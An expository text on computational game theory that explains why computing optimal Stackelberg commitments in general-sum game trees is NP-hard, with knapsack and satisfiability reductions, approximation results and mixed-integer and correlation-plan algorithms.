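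Finding one equilibrium is probably not NP-hard. NP-hardness typically comes from the difficulty of deciding whether a solution exists, but an equilibrium always exists. If the problem were NP-hard, every "no" answer to a problem in NP would also have a proof that a computer can check quickly, which most researchers doubt.

However, finding the best equilibrium is NP-hard. Gilboa and Zemel showed in 1989 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has an equilibrium that gives each player at least a given payoff. In the example, an algorithm that stops at the second equilibrium has solved the LCP but missed an equilibrium that gives player 1 almost three times as much and player 2 more too.

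### Three or more players

With a third player, the payoffs contain products of the opponents' weights, so the equilibrium conditions are polynomial equations instead of a linear complementarity problem (LCP). The path to an equilibrium is then curved, so an algorithm cannot follow it by pivoting along straight lines.

Hou follows a smooth curve instead, by adding logarithms of the sequence weights to each player's payoff. These terms have weight *t* and the true payoffs have weight 1 − *t*. In one version, the condition that weight times gap equals zero becomes

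weight × gap = *t* · (starting weight)

for each sequence that the player cannot extend further. At *t* = 1, the only solution is the starting plan. As *t* falls to zero, the condition approaches the original one. Until then, all weights stay positive, which avoids the sharp turns that occur when a sequence enters or leaves a plan. A small random change to the equations ensures that the path almost never forks. The program takes a short step along the curve, corrects the error, and repeats until *t* is below 10⁻⁴. The result is therefore approximate.

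A second version applies the logarithms to the probabilities of individual moves. Hou, Cao and Dang (2025), in *A Sequence-Form Characterization and Differentiable Path-Following Computation of Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria*, had already used a similar barrier to find normal-form perfect equilibria in games with any number of players. They compared their method with an extension of the 2002 method to more players and with a smoothed version of that extension.

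Both papers used the same two families of random games, with 20 games of each size. In the first family, three players take turns on the same kind of tree as in the 2002 experiments. The second has four players and long, narrow trees, on which two players remember only their own moves. The table gives median times in seconds, with the share of failed runs in parentheses. Hou's two methods look for any Nash equilibrium, and the other three look for a perfect equilibrium.

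| Game | Hou's two methods | Barrier | Extended 2002 method | Smoothed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 players, 5 moves | 5 and 5 | 8 | 24 (5%) | 10 |
| 3 players, 7 moves | 157 and 122 | 212 | – (70%) | 290 (25%) |
| 3 players, 8 moves | 1,048 (25%) and 989 (15%) | 2,091 (20%) | – (95%) | 2,661 (25%) |
| 4 players, 40 moves | 151 and 159 | 674 | 1,234 (5%) | 1,728 (5%) |
| 4 players, 10 moves, 10 options each | 308 and 322 | 935 | 511 (5%) | 1,137 |

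Hou and colleagues recommend the barrier method, the most reliable of their three. But on the four-player games with ten moves and four or more options at each decision, the extended 2002 method had a lower median time, although a few of its runs failed.

The eight-move trees have only 256 leaves. The 2002 program solved two-player games on the same trees in an average of 50 seconds on a much older computer. The programs differ in more than the number of players, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that losing the linear structure adds substantial computing time even when the sequence form keeps the description small.

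## Why does the linear program fail for a leader who commits in a general-sum game?

In a Stackelberg game, player 1, the leader, commits to a strategy before play begins, whereas neither player does so in a Nash equilibrium. The strategy may be randomized. Player 2, the follower, learns the strategy but not the results of the leader's random choices, and plays a best response. The Stackelberg problem is to find the commitment that earns the leader the most. The linear program for max-min strategies solves this problem in a zero-sum game, but in a general-sum game tree it is NP-hard, even if neither player ever forgets anything.

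The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described such a game in 1934 for two competing firms, one of which fixes its output first. Recent applications often involve security patrols. Letchford (2013), in *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games*, mentions a program that has scheduled vehicle checkpoints and canine patrols at Los Angeles International Airport since 2007. An attacker can watch the patrols and learn how often they visit each place, but not where they will be tomorrow.

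### What a leader gains

In the following game, each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Without commitment, the leader plays Up, which earns him 1 more than Down in either column. The follower therefore plays Left. This is the only Nash equilibrium, and the leader gets 2.

If the leader can commit to Down, the follower plays Right and he gets 3. Down is still the worse row for him in each column, but his commitment changes the column she chooses. He does even better by committing to a fair coin toss between Up and Down. Left and Right then both give the follower 1/2, and if she chooses Right, he gets (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5.

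The usual definition assumes that she breaks ties in the leader's favor, so she chooses Right. This assumption sacrifices little realism here, because if the leader plays Down 51% of the time, Right is strictly better for her and he still gets 3.49. Without the assumption, there may be no best commitment. If she broke ties against him, he could get as close to 3.5 as he liked but never reach it.

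The result of the coin toss has to stay secret until the follower has moved. If the leader tossed the coin first and then committed to the result, the follower would answer Up with Left and Down with Right, and the leader would average only 2.5.

A leader who can commit to a mixed strategy never does worse than in his favorite Nash equilibrium, because he can commit to his strategy from that equilibrium (Sauerberg and Oesterheld 2024, *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*). If he can commit only to a pure strategy, he may do worse. In the bluffing game, for example, player 1 earns 1/3 by announcing his equilibrium mixture but at most 0 by announcing any pure strategy.

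The bluffing game is zero-sum, so the leader can't gain more than 1/3 by committing either. In a zero-sum game, the follower's best response is whichever strategy gives the leader the lowest payoff. His best commitment is therefore the max-min strategy, which has the highest worst-case payoff. It doesn't matter how the follower breaks ties, because all her best responses give him the same payoff.

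### Where duality stops helping

In the sequence form, the leader chooses a realization plan *x* and the follower answers with a plan *y*. His payoffs are in the matrix *A* and hers are in *B*. The Stackelberg problem is to

- maximize *x*ᵀ*Ay* over *x* and *y*,
- where *y* maximizes *x*ᵀ*By* among all the follower's plans.

If the game is zero-sum, *B* = −*A*, so the optimal value of the follower's problem is what the leader wants to maximize. Duality then removes *y*, as in the linear program for max-min strategies.

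With a separate matrix *B*, her problem still has a dual, but its optimal value is her payoff, not his. To compute his own payoff, he has to know her plan. So *y* remains in the problem, along with the conditions that make it a best response:

- *Ex* = *e*, *Fy* = *f*, *x* ≥ 0 and *y* ≥ 0
- *s* = *F*ᵀ*v* − *B*ᵀ*x* ≥ 0
- *y*ᵀ*s* = 0.

The objective *x*ᵀ*Ay* and the last condition, complementary slackness, are not linear because both multiply unknowns by unknowns. Complementary slackness requires each of the follower's sequences to have a weight of zero or a gap of zero. The linear complementarity problem for Nash equilibrium contains such conditions for both players, but any solution is enough there, while the leader wants the best one.

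In the two-by-two game, let *p* be the probability that the leader plays Up. If *p* is at most 1/2, the follower plays Right and the leader gets 3 + *p*. If *p* is above 1/2, she plays Left and he gets 1 + *p*. As *p* increases from 0, his payoff rises from 3 to 3.5, drops to about 1.5 just past *p* = 1/2, and then rises to 2 at *p* = 1. A method that makes small improvements starting from *p* = 0.6 therefore ends at *p* = 1, with the Nash payoff of 2.

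The follower's response also switches in zero-sum games, but the leader's payoff doesn't jump when it does. In the bluffing game, player 2 switches from folding to calling when player 1 bluffs with a third of his queens, and at that point player 1's payoff is 1/3 under either reply. The leader's payoff in a zero-sum game is a minimum of linear functions, one for each pure reply, so it is concave and any local maximum is also a global maximum.

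### One linear program for each reply

Both nonlinear terms disappear once we fix the follower's strategy. Conitzer and Sandholm used this in 2006 to find the best commitment in a game given by a payoff table. For each of the follower's pure strategies *j*, their method looks for the best mixed strategy *x* to which *j* is a best response:

- maximize the leader's expected payoff from *x* against *j*
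- subject to the follower's expected payoff from *j* being at least as high as from each of her other pure strategies,
- with the probabilities in *x* nonnegative and adding up to 1.

Each of these problems is a linear program, and the solution that gives the leader the highest payoff is his optimal commitment. We only need to consider pure strategies for the follower. Once *x* is fixed, the leader's payoff is linear in the follower's strategy, so at least one of her pure best responses is as good for the leader as any mixture of them.

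In the example, Left is a best response when *p* ≥ 1 − *p*, and maximizing 1 + *p* under this condition gives *p* = 1 and a payoff of 2. Right is a best response when 1 − *p* ≥ *p*, and maximizing 3 + *p* under this condition gives *p* = 1/2 and a payoff of 3.5. The leader therefore commits to *p* = 1/2, which gives the higher payoff. If one of the follower's strategies is never a best response, its program has no feasible solution and the method skips it.

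The method solves one linear program for each column of the table, so it runs in polynomial time. Letchford remarks that we can't hope to do better than linear programming here, since finding max-min strategies is a special case and is already as hard as linear programming.

For a game tree, the table has a column for every plan of the follower. Each linear program would have a variable for every plan of the leader and a constraint for every plan of the follower, and both numbers can be exponential. The sequence form fixes this part of the problem. Bošanský and Čermák, in *Sequence-Form Algorithm for Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, take one pure realization plan *y* of the follower, made up of zeros and ones, and solve the following program:

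- maximize *x*ᵀ(*Ay*)
- subject to *Ex* = *e* and *x* ≥ 0,
- *F*ᵀ*v* − *B*ᵀ*x* ≥ 0, with equality for every sequence that *y* uses.

The last line combines the dual of the follower's problem with complementary slackness. At each information set she can reach under *y*, it forces the move in her plan to be at least as good for her as the alternatives. The plan must specify a move at every such set. Otherwise the program could freely raise the value of an omitted set, and the constraints would no longer ensure that *y* is a best response.

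This program has one unknown for each of the leader's sequences, one for each of the follower's information sets, and one for *v*₀, so it is about as large as the tree. But there is one such program for each of the follower's reduced pure strategies. In the games with nine alternating moves, when player 2 is the follower, there are 32,768 programs with only 429 unknowns each.

The sequence form therefore removes the leader's exponential number of plans from the problem, but not the follower's. If the follower has few plans, the problem is still practical to solve even when the leader has very many. Suppose we change the payoffs in the 20-card bluffing game so that it is no longer zero-sum, and player 1 leads. He has over a million plans, but player 2 can only call or fold, so we need to solve only two linear programs with 43 unknowns each.

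If player 2 leads in the same game, the method has to solve more than a million linear programs. This version is also easy, though, because she chooses only her calling probability *q*. For each card, player 1's payoffs from betting and from checking are linear in *q*, so he switches between the two at most once as *q* rises from 0 to 1. That gives at most 20 switches and 21 plans to consider. A large number of follower plans therefore doesn't prove that a problem is hard, because there may be an efficient way to ignore most of them. Letchford and Conitzer proved in 2010 that no such way exists in general unless P = NP.

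### A knapsack inside a game tree

The first proof uses the knapsack problem. Each item has a value and a weight, and the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items whose total weight is within a given limit. The problem is NP-hard when the numbers can be large.

Letchford and Conitzer turn a list of *N* items into a game between a leader and a follower. Everyone sees every move:

1. The follower stays out or enters. If she stays out, she loses the weight limit and the leader gets 0.
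2. If she enters, chance picks one of the items with equal probability.
3. The follower pays or refuses. If she pays, she loses *N* times the item's weight and the leader gains *N* times its value.
4. If she refuses, the leader punishes her or lets her off. Punishment costs her *N* times the item's weight. The leader gets 0 either way.

Suppose there are two items, with values 3 and 2 and a weight of 2 each, and the limit is 3. The best packing contains only the first item, because both together weigh 4. The game has these outcomes:

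| Play | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 0 | −3 |
| Item 1, pays | 6 | −4 |
| Item 2, pays | 4 | −4 |
| Either item, refuses, punished | 0 | −4 |
| Either item, refuses, let off | 0 | 0 |

The leader commits to punish a refusal with probability *q*₁ for item 1 and *q*₂ for item 2. The follower pays only if punishment is certain, and even then only because she breaks the tie in his favor. If there is any chance that he will let her off, she refuses. She has five plans, so the method of Conitzer and Sandholm needs five linear programs:

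| Follower's plan | When it is a best response | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | *q*₁ + *q*₂ ≥ 3/2 | 0 |
| Enter, refuse both | *q*₁ + *q*₂ ≤ 3/2 | 0 |
| Enter, pay only for item 1 | *q*₁ = 1 and *q*₂ ≤ 1/2 | 3 |
| Enter, pay only for item 2 | *q*₂ = 1 and *q*₁ ≤ 1/2 | 2 |
| Enter, pay for both | never | – |

The follower never pays for both items, because entering would then cost her (4 + 4)/2 = 4 on average, while staying out costs 3. The leader's best commitment is to punish every refusal to pay for item 1 and never punish a refusal to pay for item 2. This earns him 6/2 = 3, the value of the best packing.

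The same holds for any list of items. The factor *N* in the payoffs cancels the 1/*N* chance of drawing each item, so the leader earns the total value of the items for which he makes a firm threat, and the follower loses those items' total weight if she enters. She enters as long as this weight is within the limit, so the best set of threats is the best packing. The tree has only 3*N* + 1 leaves, so a polynomial-time algorithm for the Stackelberg problem would solve the knapsack problem in polynomial time.

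Unless P equals NP, therefore, no reformulation can express every Stackelberg problem as a linear program that a computer can construct in polynomial time. Solving such programs would solve the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, in polynomial time.

The packing problem is hard because the items are indivisible. If the leader could take half of item 2, he would use up the limit exactly and get 3 + 1 = 4, and a simple linear program would find the best fractions. In the game, however, punishing half the time for item 2 gains him nothing, because the follower still refuses, and it lowers her payoff from entering. This follows from the either-or condition *y*ᵀ*s* = 0, which is less restrictive if the leader may send the follower signals during play. *Using Correlated Strategies for Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Čermák, Bošanský and colleagues) shows that a single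 linear program is then enough again for games without chance moves.

The same tree becomes easy if we make the players' interests opposed. If we keep the leader's payoffs and make the follower lose whatever he wins, she never pays, and he gets 0 whatever he threatens. If we instead keep her payoffs and make him win whatever she loses, he should punish every refusal. In the example, she then stays out and he wins 3. Neither version requires him to choose a subset of the items. In the original game he must, because he wants her to enter and pay, and she will not if he asks for too much.

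### A formula inside a game tree

The knapsack game has no hidden information, but it needs chance moves. Letchford and Conitzer's second proof uses a game without chance moves, in which the leader can't see some of the follower's moves. The proof uses the satisfiability problem with three literals per clause, where a literal is a variable or its negation.

Let there be *n* variables. The follower opens by choosing one of several branches, and the leader does not see which. He then names a variable. What happens next depends on the branch:

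- In the target branch, the follower hears the variable and picks "true" or "false". The leader, without seeing her pick, does the same. Both get 1 if they match and 0 otherwise.
- There is one branch for each variable. The follower gets *n* if the leader named this variable and 0 if he did not.
- There is one branch for each clause. If the named variable is in the clause, the leader picks "true" or "false" for it. The follower gets *n*/2 if his pick makes the literal in the clause false. Otherwise she gets 0.

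The leader gets 0 outside the target branch, so he wants the follower to choose it. When he picks a value for a variable, he cannot tell whether he is in the target branch or a clause branch, so he has to use the same strategy in both.

Unlike the player in Koller and Megiddo's satisfiability game, the leader has perfect recall, because he remembers the variable he named and never knew the branch.

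The follower chooses the target only under three conditions:

1. The leader names each variable with probability exactly 1/*n*. If he named one of them more often, its branch would pay her more than 1, and the target never pays more than 1.
2. He does not randomize between "true" and "false". Each variable branch now pays her exactly 1. If she could not be sure of matching his pick, the target would pay less than that.
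3. His picks satisfy every clause. Each false literal in a clause adds (1/*n*)·(*n*/2) = 1/2 to her expected payoff from that clause's branch. One or two false literals give her at most 1, but three give her 3/2.

By the second condition, the leader's picks form an assignment of true and false to the variables. If it satisfies all the clauses, the follower breaks ties in his favor and chooses the target, and he gets 1. If no assignment satisfies them all, he gets 0 whatever he commits to.

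For example, take the clauses "*a* or *b* or *c*" and "not *a*, or not *b*, or *c*". If the leader commits to making *a* and *b* true and *c* false, the first clause has one false literal, so its branch gives the follower a payoff of 1/2. The second clause has three false literals and its branch gives her 3/2, so she chooses that branch and the leader gets nothing. If he makes *c* true as well, the first branch gives her 0 and the second gives her 1, so no branch gives her more than the target.

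This proof depends on ties even more than the first one, since the target often gives the follower exactly the same payoff as competing branches. Farina, Marchesi and colleagues show in *Trembling-Hand Perfection in Extensive-Form Games with Commitment* that the problem stays hard even if she does not break ties in the leader's favor. They change her payoffs so that a variable's branch attracts her when the leader names that variable too rarely, and each false literal gives her slightly less than before. With three variables, all named equally often, her payoff is 1 at the target, about 0.98 at a variable branch, about 0.89 at a clause with two false literals, and about 1.33 at a clause with three. If an assignment satisfies the formula, the leader can make the target strictly better for her than everything else, so he gets 1 however she breaks ties. If no assignment does, he gets less than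 1.

This tree is also easy to solve when the game is zero-sum. Suppose the follower keeps her original payoffs and the leader loses whatever she wins. He can name each variable with equal probability and toss a fair coin to choose "true" or "false". The target then gives her 1/2, each clause branch 3/4, and each variable branch 1. He can't keep her payoff below 1, because he always names some variable with probability at least 1/*n*. This strategy is optimal whether or not the formula is satisfiable, so he never has to look for an assignment. In the general-sum game, the coin toss would defeat his purpose, because he needs the follower to be able to predict his picks.

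If we instead keep the leader's payoffs and give the follower their negatives, the follower avoids the target or picks a branch where both players get 0, and the value is 0.

### Which ingredient makes the problem hard?

Both reductions use two players with perfect recall, so the sequence-form linear program would solve either tree if the payoffs were zero-sum. The hardness therefore requires general-sum payoffs, but they are not sufficient, because a two-player general-sum tree with perfect information and no chance moves can be solved in polynomial time.

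The hard games have some source of uncertainty as well as general-sum payoffs, and any of several kinds of uncertainty is enough. *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* (Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) proves that simultaneous moves are enough, even if the players see everything that happened before. The proof also reduces from the knapsack problem, but the leader has to supply the randomness that chance provided in the first reduction. He names an item, and at the same time the follower either agrees to play on or guesses which item he will name. A correct guess gives her such a high payoff that she would guess whenever he favored one item. To get her to play on, he has to name all the items equally often.

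A second follower can play the role of chance. Suppose she can leave at once with 1/2, which gives the leader 0, or stay and let him choose between Left and Right. Left gives her 1, and Right gives her 0 but gives him more than Left does. She stays only if he commits to Left with probability at least 1/2. Since he prefers Right, his best commitment is to choose each with probability 1/2. Letchford stacks such choices to produce any number of equally likely outcomes, and uses them in place of chance in the knapsack game. The Stackelberg problem with three players is therefore NP-hard even with perfect information and no chance moves.

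With two players, deciding whether the leader can earn at least a given amount is in NP. The right plan for the follower is enough to prove that the leader can, because solving the single linear program for that plan verifies the amount. Bošanský and Čermák also show that the problem is in NP by writing it as a mixed-integer program about as large as the game tree. Since the problem is also NP-hard, it is NP-complete.

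Commitment and Nash equilibrium thus compare differently in tables and in trees:

| Two-player game | Payoff table | Tree with perfect recall |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum, either problem | polynomial | polynomial |
| General-sum, one Nash equilibrium | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |
| General-sum, best commitment | polynomial | NP-hard |

The best commitment is easier to find than a Nash equilibrium when the game is given as a table, but probably harder when it is given as a tree. This is because the best commitment has to beat every alternative commitment, and a tree can contain exponentially many follower plans that lead to different alternatives.

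### How close can an algorithm come?

Many NP-hard problems, including the knapsack problem, become manageable if we accept a slightly worse solution. The same is true of the game built from the knapsack problem. For trees with chance moves and perfect information, Bošanský and colleagues give an algorithm that comes within any chosen ε of the leader's best payoff. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the tree, the range of the leader's payoffs and 1/ε. They leave open whether such an algorithm exists for games with simultaneous moves and no chance, and conjecture that it does not.

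In the satisfiability game, the leader can get either 1 or 0. A polynomial-time algorithm that always secured him one percent of the best possible payoff would give him a positive payoff exactly when the formula is satisfiable, and would therefore solve the satisfiability problem. So unless P = NP, no such algorithm can guarantee the leader any positive share of the optimum when there is hidden information on his side.

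A more common kind of hidden information concerns the follower's preferences. In a Bayesian game, chance first draws the follower's type, which determines her payoffs. She knows her type, but the leader doesn't. For instance, an airport may face attackers with different aims. If there are *k* types, the follower's plan has to specify a response for each, so the number of plans grows exponentially with *k*.

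Letchford shows that this problem is very hard to approximate even if each type has only two moves, using the problem of finding a largest independent set in a network. An independent set is a group of points of which no two are linked. The game has one type and one leader move for every point, and all types are equally likely. The leader gets 1 if the follower plays *A* and 0 if she plays *B*. With *k* points, her payoffs are:

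- *A* gives type *i* a payoff of *k* if the leader plays *i*, and 0 otherwise.
- *B* gives type *i* a payoff of 1 + *k*² if the leader plays a point linked to *i*, and 1 otherwise.

To get type *i* to play *A*, the leader has to play point *i* with probability at least 1/*k*. But if he plays a point that often, *B* is worth at least 1 + *k* to every type linked to that point, and *A* is worth at most *k*, so those types play *B*. The types that play *A* therefore form an independent set. Conversely, he can get every type in an independent set to play *A* by playing only its points, equally often. On a line of three points, he should play each end half the time. The two end types then get 3/2 from *A* and 1 from *B*, the middle type gets 10 from *B*, and the leader earns 2/3.

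The leader's best payoff is the size of the largest independent set divided by *k*. Approximating that size within a factor of *k* to the power 1 − ε is NP-hard for any fixed ε above 0, so approximating the leader's payoff within that factor is also NP-hard.

A very simple method comes as close to the optimum as this bound allows. The leader finds the best commitment against each follower type alone, then evaluates each of these commitments against the full mix of types and uses the best. If none of the leader's payoffs is negative, this secures at least 1/*k* of the optimum, because at least one type must contribute 1/*k* or more of what the optimal commitment earns, and the commitment tailored to that type earns at least as much from it.

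If the leader has a list of possible types but no probabilities for them, he may want the commitment with the best guarantee against all of them. Even the 1/*k* share is then out of reach. Letchford encodes a formula with *n* variables in a game where the leader has one move for each literal, and he gets 0 if the follower plays *A* and 1 if she plays anything else. There are two kinds of type:

- A variable's type plays *A* if the leader puts more than 1/*n* of his probability on the variable and its negation together.
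- A clause's type plays *A* unless at least one literal in the clause has a probability of 1/*n* or more.

The variable types prevent the leader from giving both a variable and its negation a probability of 1/*n*, and the clause types require every clause to contain a literal with that probability. He can meet both conditions only by choosing a satisfying assignment and playing its *n* true literals equally often. His guarantee is then 1. If the formula has no satisfying assignment, his guarantee is 0. This result holds even if the follower has only four moves.

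## How are commitments computed in spite of the hardness?

Finding the best commitment is NP-hard in general, but some kinds of game lack the features that make it hard, and a pass through the tree or a single linear program solves them. In the remaining games, a program has to search among the follower's plans, though it can rule out most of them without examining each one. Such searches have solved games in which the follower has more than ten million plans.

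### Payoff pairs from the leaves up

The following game is adapted from an example by Bošanský and colleagues. The follower stays out or goes in. If she goes in, she chooses *A* or *B*, and the leader, who sees her choice, then picks one of two options. Each pair gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's:

| Follower's moves | Leader's first option | Leader's second option |
|---|---|---|
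| Out | 0, 2 (the game ends) | – |
| In, *A* | 4, 0 | 0, 2 |
| In, *B* | 0, 1 | 1, 3 |

Both players see every move here, and chance plays no part. For two-player games of this kind, Letchford gives an algorithm that works up from the leaves. At each node, it computes the set of payoff pairs that the leader can bring about by committing to his behavior below that node:

1. A leaf has only its own pair.
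2. At a leader's node, he can mix his moves, so the set also contains averages of pairs that follow different moves.
3. At a follower's node, he can steer her toward one move by threatening to give her as little as possible after the others. A pair survives only if it gives her at least as much as the best she could get under these threats.

In the example, the leader can limit the follower to 1 after *B*, so he can get her to play *A* only if *A* gives her at least 1. The pairs that remain after *A* run from 2, 1 to 0, 2. All the pairs after *B* remain, because he can limit her to 0 after *A*. She can secure 2 by staying out at the start, so he needs a pair that gives her at least 2. The best such pair for him is 1, 3, so he commits to the second option after *B* and gets 1.

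A second pass, from the root down, turns the chosen pair into a strategy. With *n* decision nodes and *m* leaves, the algorithm takes time proportional to *nm*². The sets on one level of the tree have at most *m* corner points in total, because a new corner such as 2, 1 always replaces one that a threat has ruled out, so at most about *m*²/2 line segments connect these corners. If the leader can commit only to pure strategies, the sets contain only leaves, and the time is proportional to *nm* for any number of players.

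### What signals change

The leader can get more than 1 if he may also send the follower signals. Suppose he secretly tosses a coin before the game and tells her what to play once she has gone in:

- On heads, he recommends *A*. He mixes his two options equally after *A* and takes the first option after *B*. Both moves then give her 1, so she may as well obey.
- On tails, he recommends *B*. He takes the second option after *B* and the first after *A*. Obeying gives her 3 and disobeying gives her 0.

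Before she hears the recommendation, going in is worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2 to her, the same as staying out. The leader gets (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5.

This is a Stackelberg extensive-form correlated equilibrium. The leader chooses a joint probability distribution over his own plans and the recommendations to the follower. The follower learns each recommendation only when she reaches the information set it concerns, and obeying must be a best response for her. Among all such distributions, the leader picks the one that gives him the highest expected payoff. He never does worse than he would without signals, since he can always recommend the same moves.

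Signals also make the computation easier because they let the leader average payoff pairs that follow different moves of the follower, which makes every set of pairs convex. This helps at chance nodes, where the algorithm has to average one pair from each branch. Without signals, the set for each item in the knapsack game used to prove hardness has one part where the follower pays and another where she refuses, so *N* items give 2ᴺ combinations of parts. When the sets are convex polygons, their average has at most as many edges as the polygons have in total.

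In the earlier example with two items, the best packing earned the leader 3. For item 2, he can now toss a coin to decide whether to tell the follower that he will punish a refusal or that he will not. She pays when he threatens her and refuses when he does not. Her average loss from entering is (4 + 2)/2 = 3, the same as her loss from staying out, and he earns (6 + 2)/2 = 4. He has in effect packed half of item 2, as in the easy version of the problem, where items can be divided.

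When the leader can send signals, Bošanský and colleagues solve perfect-information trees in time proportional to *nm*, even with chance moves. If the players also move simultaneously but see the results, a single linear program is enough. The leader can punish disobedience as soon as he sees it, so the method first computes the lowest payoff he can hold the follower to in each part of the tree and uses these values as constants.

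Signals do not make commitments easy to compute in every game. In the team game built from the satisfiability problem, one teammate sees only a clause and the other only a variable. If one is the leader and the other the follower, finding the leader's best recommendations means finding the team's best joint plan, which is NP-hard.

| Two-player tree | Pure commitment | Randomized commitment | Randomized, with signals |
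|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect information, no chance | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Perfect information, chance | NP-hard | NP-hard | polynomial |
| Simultaneous moves, no chance | polynomial | NP-hard | polynomial |
| Simultaneous moves, chance | NP-hard | NP-hard | polynomial |
| Other hidden information, no chance | NP-hard | NP-hard | polynomial |
| Other hidden information, chance | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

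Pure commitment is easy with simultaneous moves and no chance because the follower already knows what the leader will do, as if the leader had moved first. A second follower can make even the most favorable case in the last column hard. Bošanský and colleagues cite a 2016 thesis by Černý which proves that the problem with signals is NP-hard for three or more players without chance moves. They withdrew an earlier proof that the problem with signals is hard for games drawn as graphs, in which different paths can lead to the same position, and that question is open.

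The approximation scheme mentioned earlier, for perfect-information trees with chance moves, keeps a table at each node. For each rounded payoff to the leader, the table lists the largest payoff he can give the follower at the same time. The scheme rounds only the leader's payoffs, because a small error in the follower's could change the move she chooses. For a tree of size *T* and height *H*, with leader payoffs in a range of width *U*, it comes within ε of the optimum in time proportional to *T*·(*UH*/ε)³, or *T*·(*UH*/ε)² for pure commitments.

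### One binary variable for each follower sequence

Hidden information often rules out these shortcuts. Bošanský and Čermák published the first algorithm designed for such trees in 2015. Their best version is a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. The leader's realization plan *x* is unrestricted, while the follower's plan *y* may contain only zeros and ones. The program is to

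- maximize the sum, over all leaves *z*, of *p*(*z*) times the leader's payoff and the probability of the chance moves,
- subject to *Ex* = *e*, *x* ≥ 0 and *Fy* = *f*, with each *y*(τ) equal to 0 or 1,
- *s* = *F*ᵀ*v* − *B*ᵀ*x*, with 0 ≤ *s*(τ) ≤ *M*·(1 − *y*(τ)) for each follower sequence τ,
- 0 ≤ *p*(*z*) ≤ *x*(σ) and *p*(*z*) ≤ *y*(τ), where σ and τ are the players' sequences at *z*,
- the numbers *p*(*z*), weighted by the chance probabilities, add up to 1.

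The third line replaces the nonlinear condition *y*ᵀ*s* = 0. It forces the gap *s*(τ) to zero if the follower uses τ, and otherwise allows any gap up to *M*, a constant large enough that the limit has no effect.

The numbers *p*(*z*) replace the products *x*(σ)·*y*(τ) in the leader's payoff. Because *y*(τ) is 0 or 1, each product equals the smaller of its two factors. With upper limits alone, *p*(*z*) could be set to zero wherever the leader loses. The last line prevents this by requiring a total of 1, which is reached only if *p*(*z*) is at its limit for every *z* that chance can reach.

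The program is about as large as the tree. A solver first lets the binary variables take fractional values, which gives an ordinary linear program and an upper bound on the leader's payoff. It then fixes the variables one by one and abandons any branch whose bound is no higher than the payoff of a solution it has already found. The bounds can be weak, however. If *M* is 1,000, a value of *y*(τ) = 0.99 still permits a gap of 10.

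Bošanský and Čermák tested the method on a game in which the follower tries to cross a network unseen while the leader moves two patrols. The follower leaves tracks that the patrols may find, and can use a turn to erase them. The table gives each method's solving time in seconds with CPLEX. The first two methods work on the normal form, and the last two on the sequence form.

| Method | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps |
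|---|---|---|---|
| One linear program per follower plan, normal form | 89 | 7,764 | – |
| Mixed-integer program, normal form | 122 | 3,067 | – |
| One linear program per follower plan, sequence form | 41 | 2,485 | – |
| Mixed-integer program, sequence form | 19 | 676 | 22,847 |

The six-step game has about 860,000 nodes but only 470 follower plans, which favors methods that scale poorly with the number of follower plans. The difference in running time was greater on randomly generated games. With 4,000 follower plans, solving one normal-form program per plan took over 80 minutes, while the sequence-form mixed-integer program took 0.225 seconds. The largest random games had more than ten million follower plans and took up to two days to solve.

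The players' payoffs in those games had a correlation of −0.5. At −0.8, the average time for 4,000 plans rose to 0.41 seconds, and at −0.2 it fell to 0.193. Games became harder for this program as the players' interests became more opposed, although the fully zero-sum case, at −1, is easy.

### Recommendations as a linear program

A year later, Čermák and colleagues obtained better bounds from the version of the problem with signals. For a leader sequence σ and a follower sequence τ, let *p*(σ, τ) be the probability that the leader draws a plan containing σ together with recommendations containing τ. Von Stengel and Forges introduced such tables of probabilities in 2008 and called them correlation plans. A correlation plan replaces the product of unknowns *x*(σ)·*y*(τ) with a single unknown, which repeats the step that led to the sequence form.

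Without chance moves, the leader's best correlated commitment solves this linear program:

- maximize the sum of *A*(σ, τ)·*p*(σ, τ), where *A* is the leader's payoff matrix,
- subject to *p*(∅, ∅) = 1 and *p* ≥ 0,
- at each leader information set *h*, the sum of *p*(σ(*h*)*c*, τ) over the moves *c* equals *p*(σ(*h*), τ),
- at each follower information set *k*, the sum of *p*(σ, τ(*k*)*d*) over the moves *d* equals *p*(σ, τ(*k*)),
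- after each recommendation, obeying gives the follower at least as much as any other move followed by her best later play.

The last condition uses the inequalities from the dual of a best-response problem. It has a separate set of values for each recommendation, because each recommendation may reveal something different about the leader's plan. The leader needs no such condition because he is already committed.

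The program needs *p*(σ, τ) only for pairs of sequences whose decisions can affect each other in the same play. In the example, the follower can choose between *A* and *B* without knowing the leader's plans for another part of the tree. The number of these pairs is at most quadratic in the size of the tree.

In games with chance moves, the equations can allow tables that no pair of plans can produce. Suppose chance deals each player a card marked 0 or 1, which the other cannot see, and each player says yes or no. Consider a table *p* in which the answers always differ when both cards are 1 and always match otherwise. Each player says yes or no with equal probability whatever the cards are, so the table satisfies the equations. But no pair of plans can produce these answers, because if the answers match for the other three deals, they must also match when both cards are 1.

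This cannot happen without chance moves, because the two players' moves so far then lead to a single node, which determines which decision comes next and who makes it. The players therefore cannot each face two alternative decisions in all four combinations, as they do in the card game. Von Stengel and Forges proved that, without chance moves, the equations describe exactly the distributions that players can carry out.

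### From recommendations back to an ordinary commitment

The value of the program with signals is an upper bound on what the leader can get without them. If the solution recommends only one move at each of the follower's information sets, the signals tell her nothing, and the leader's strategy is an ordinary Stackelberg commitment. Otherwise, Čermák and colleagues search for one:

1. Find the information set nearest the root with more than one recommended move.
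2. Create one branch for each move there, with added equations that force the leader to recommend that move alone.
3. Solve the branch with the highest upper bound. If its recommendations are still inconsistent, split it again.
4. Stop when no open branch has a bound above the best ordinary commitment found so far.

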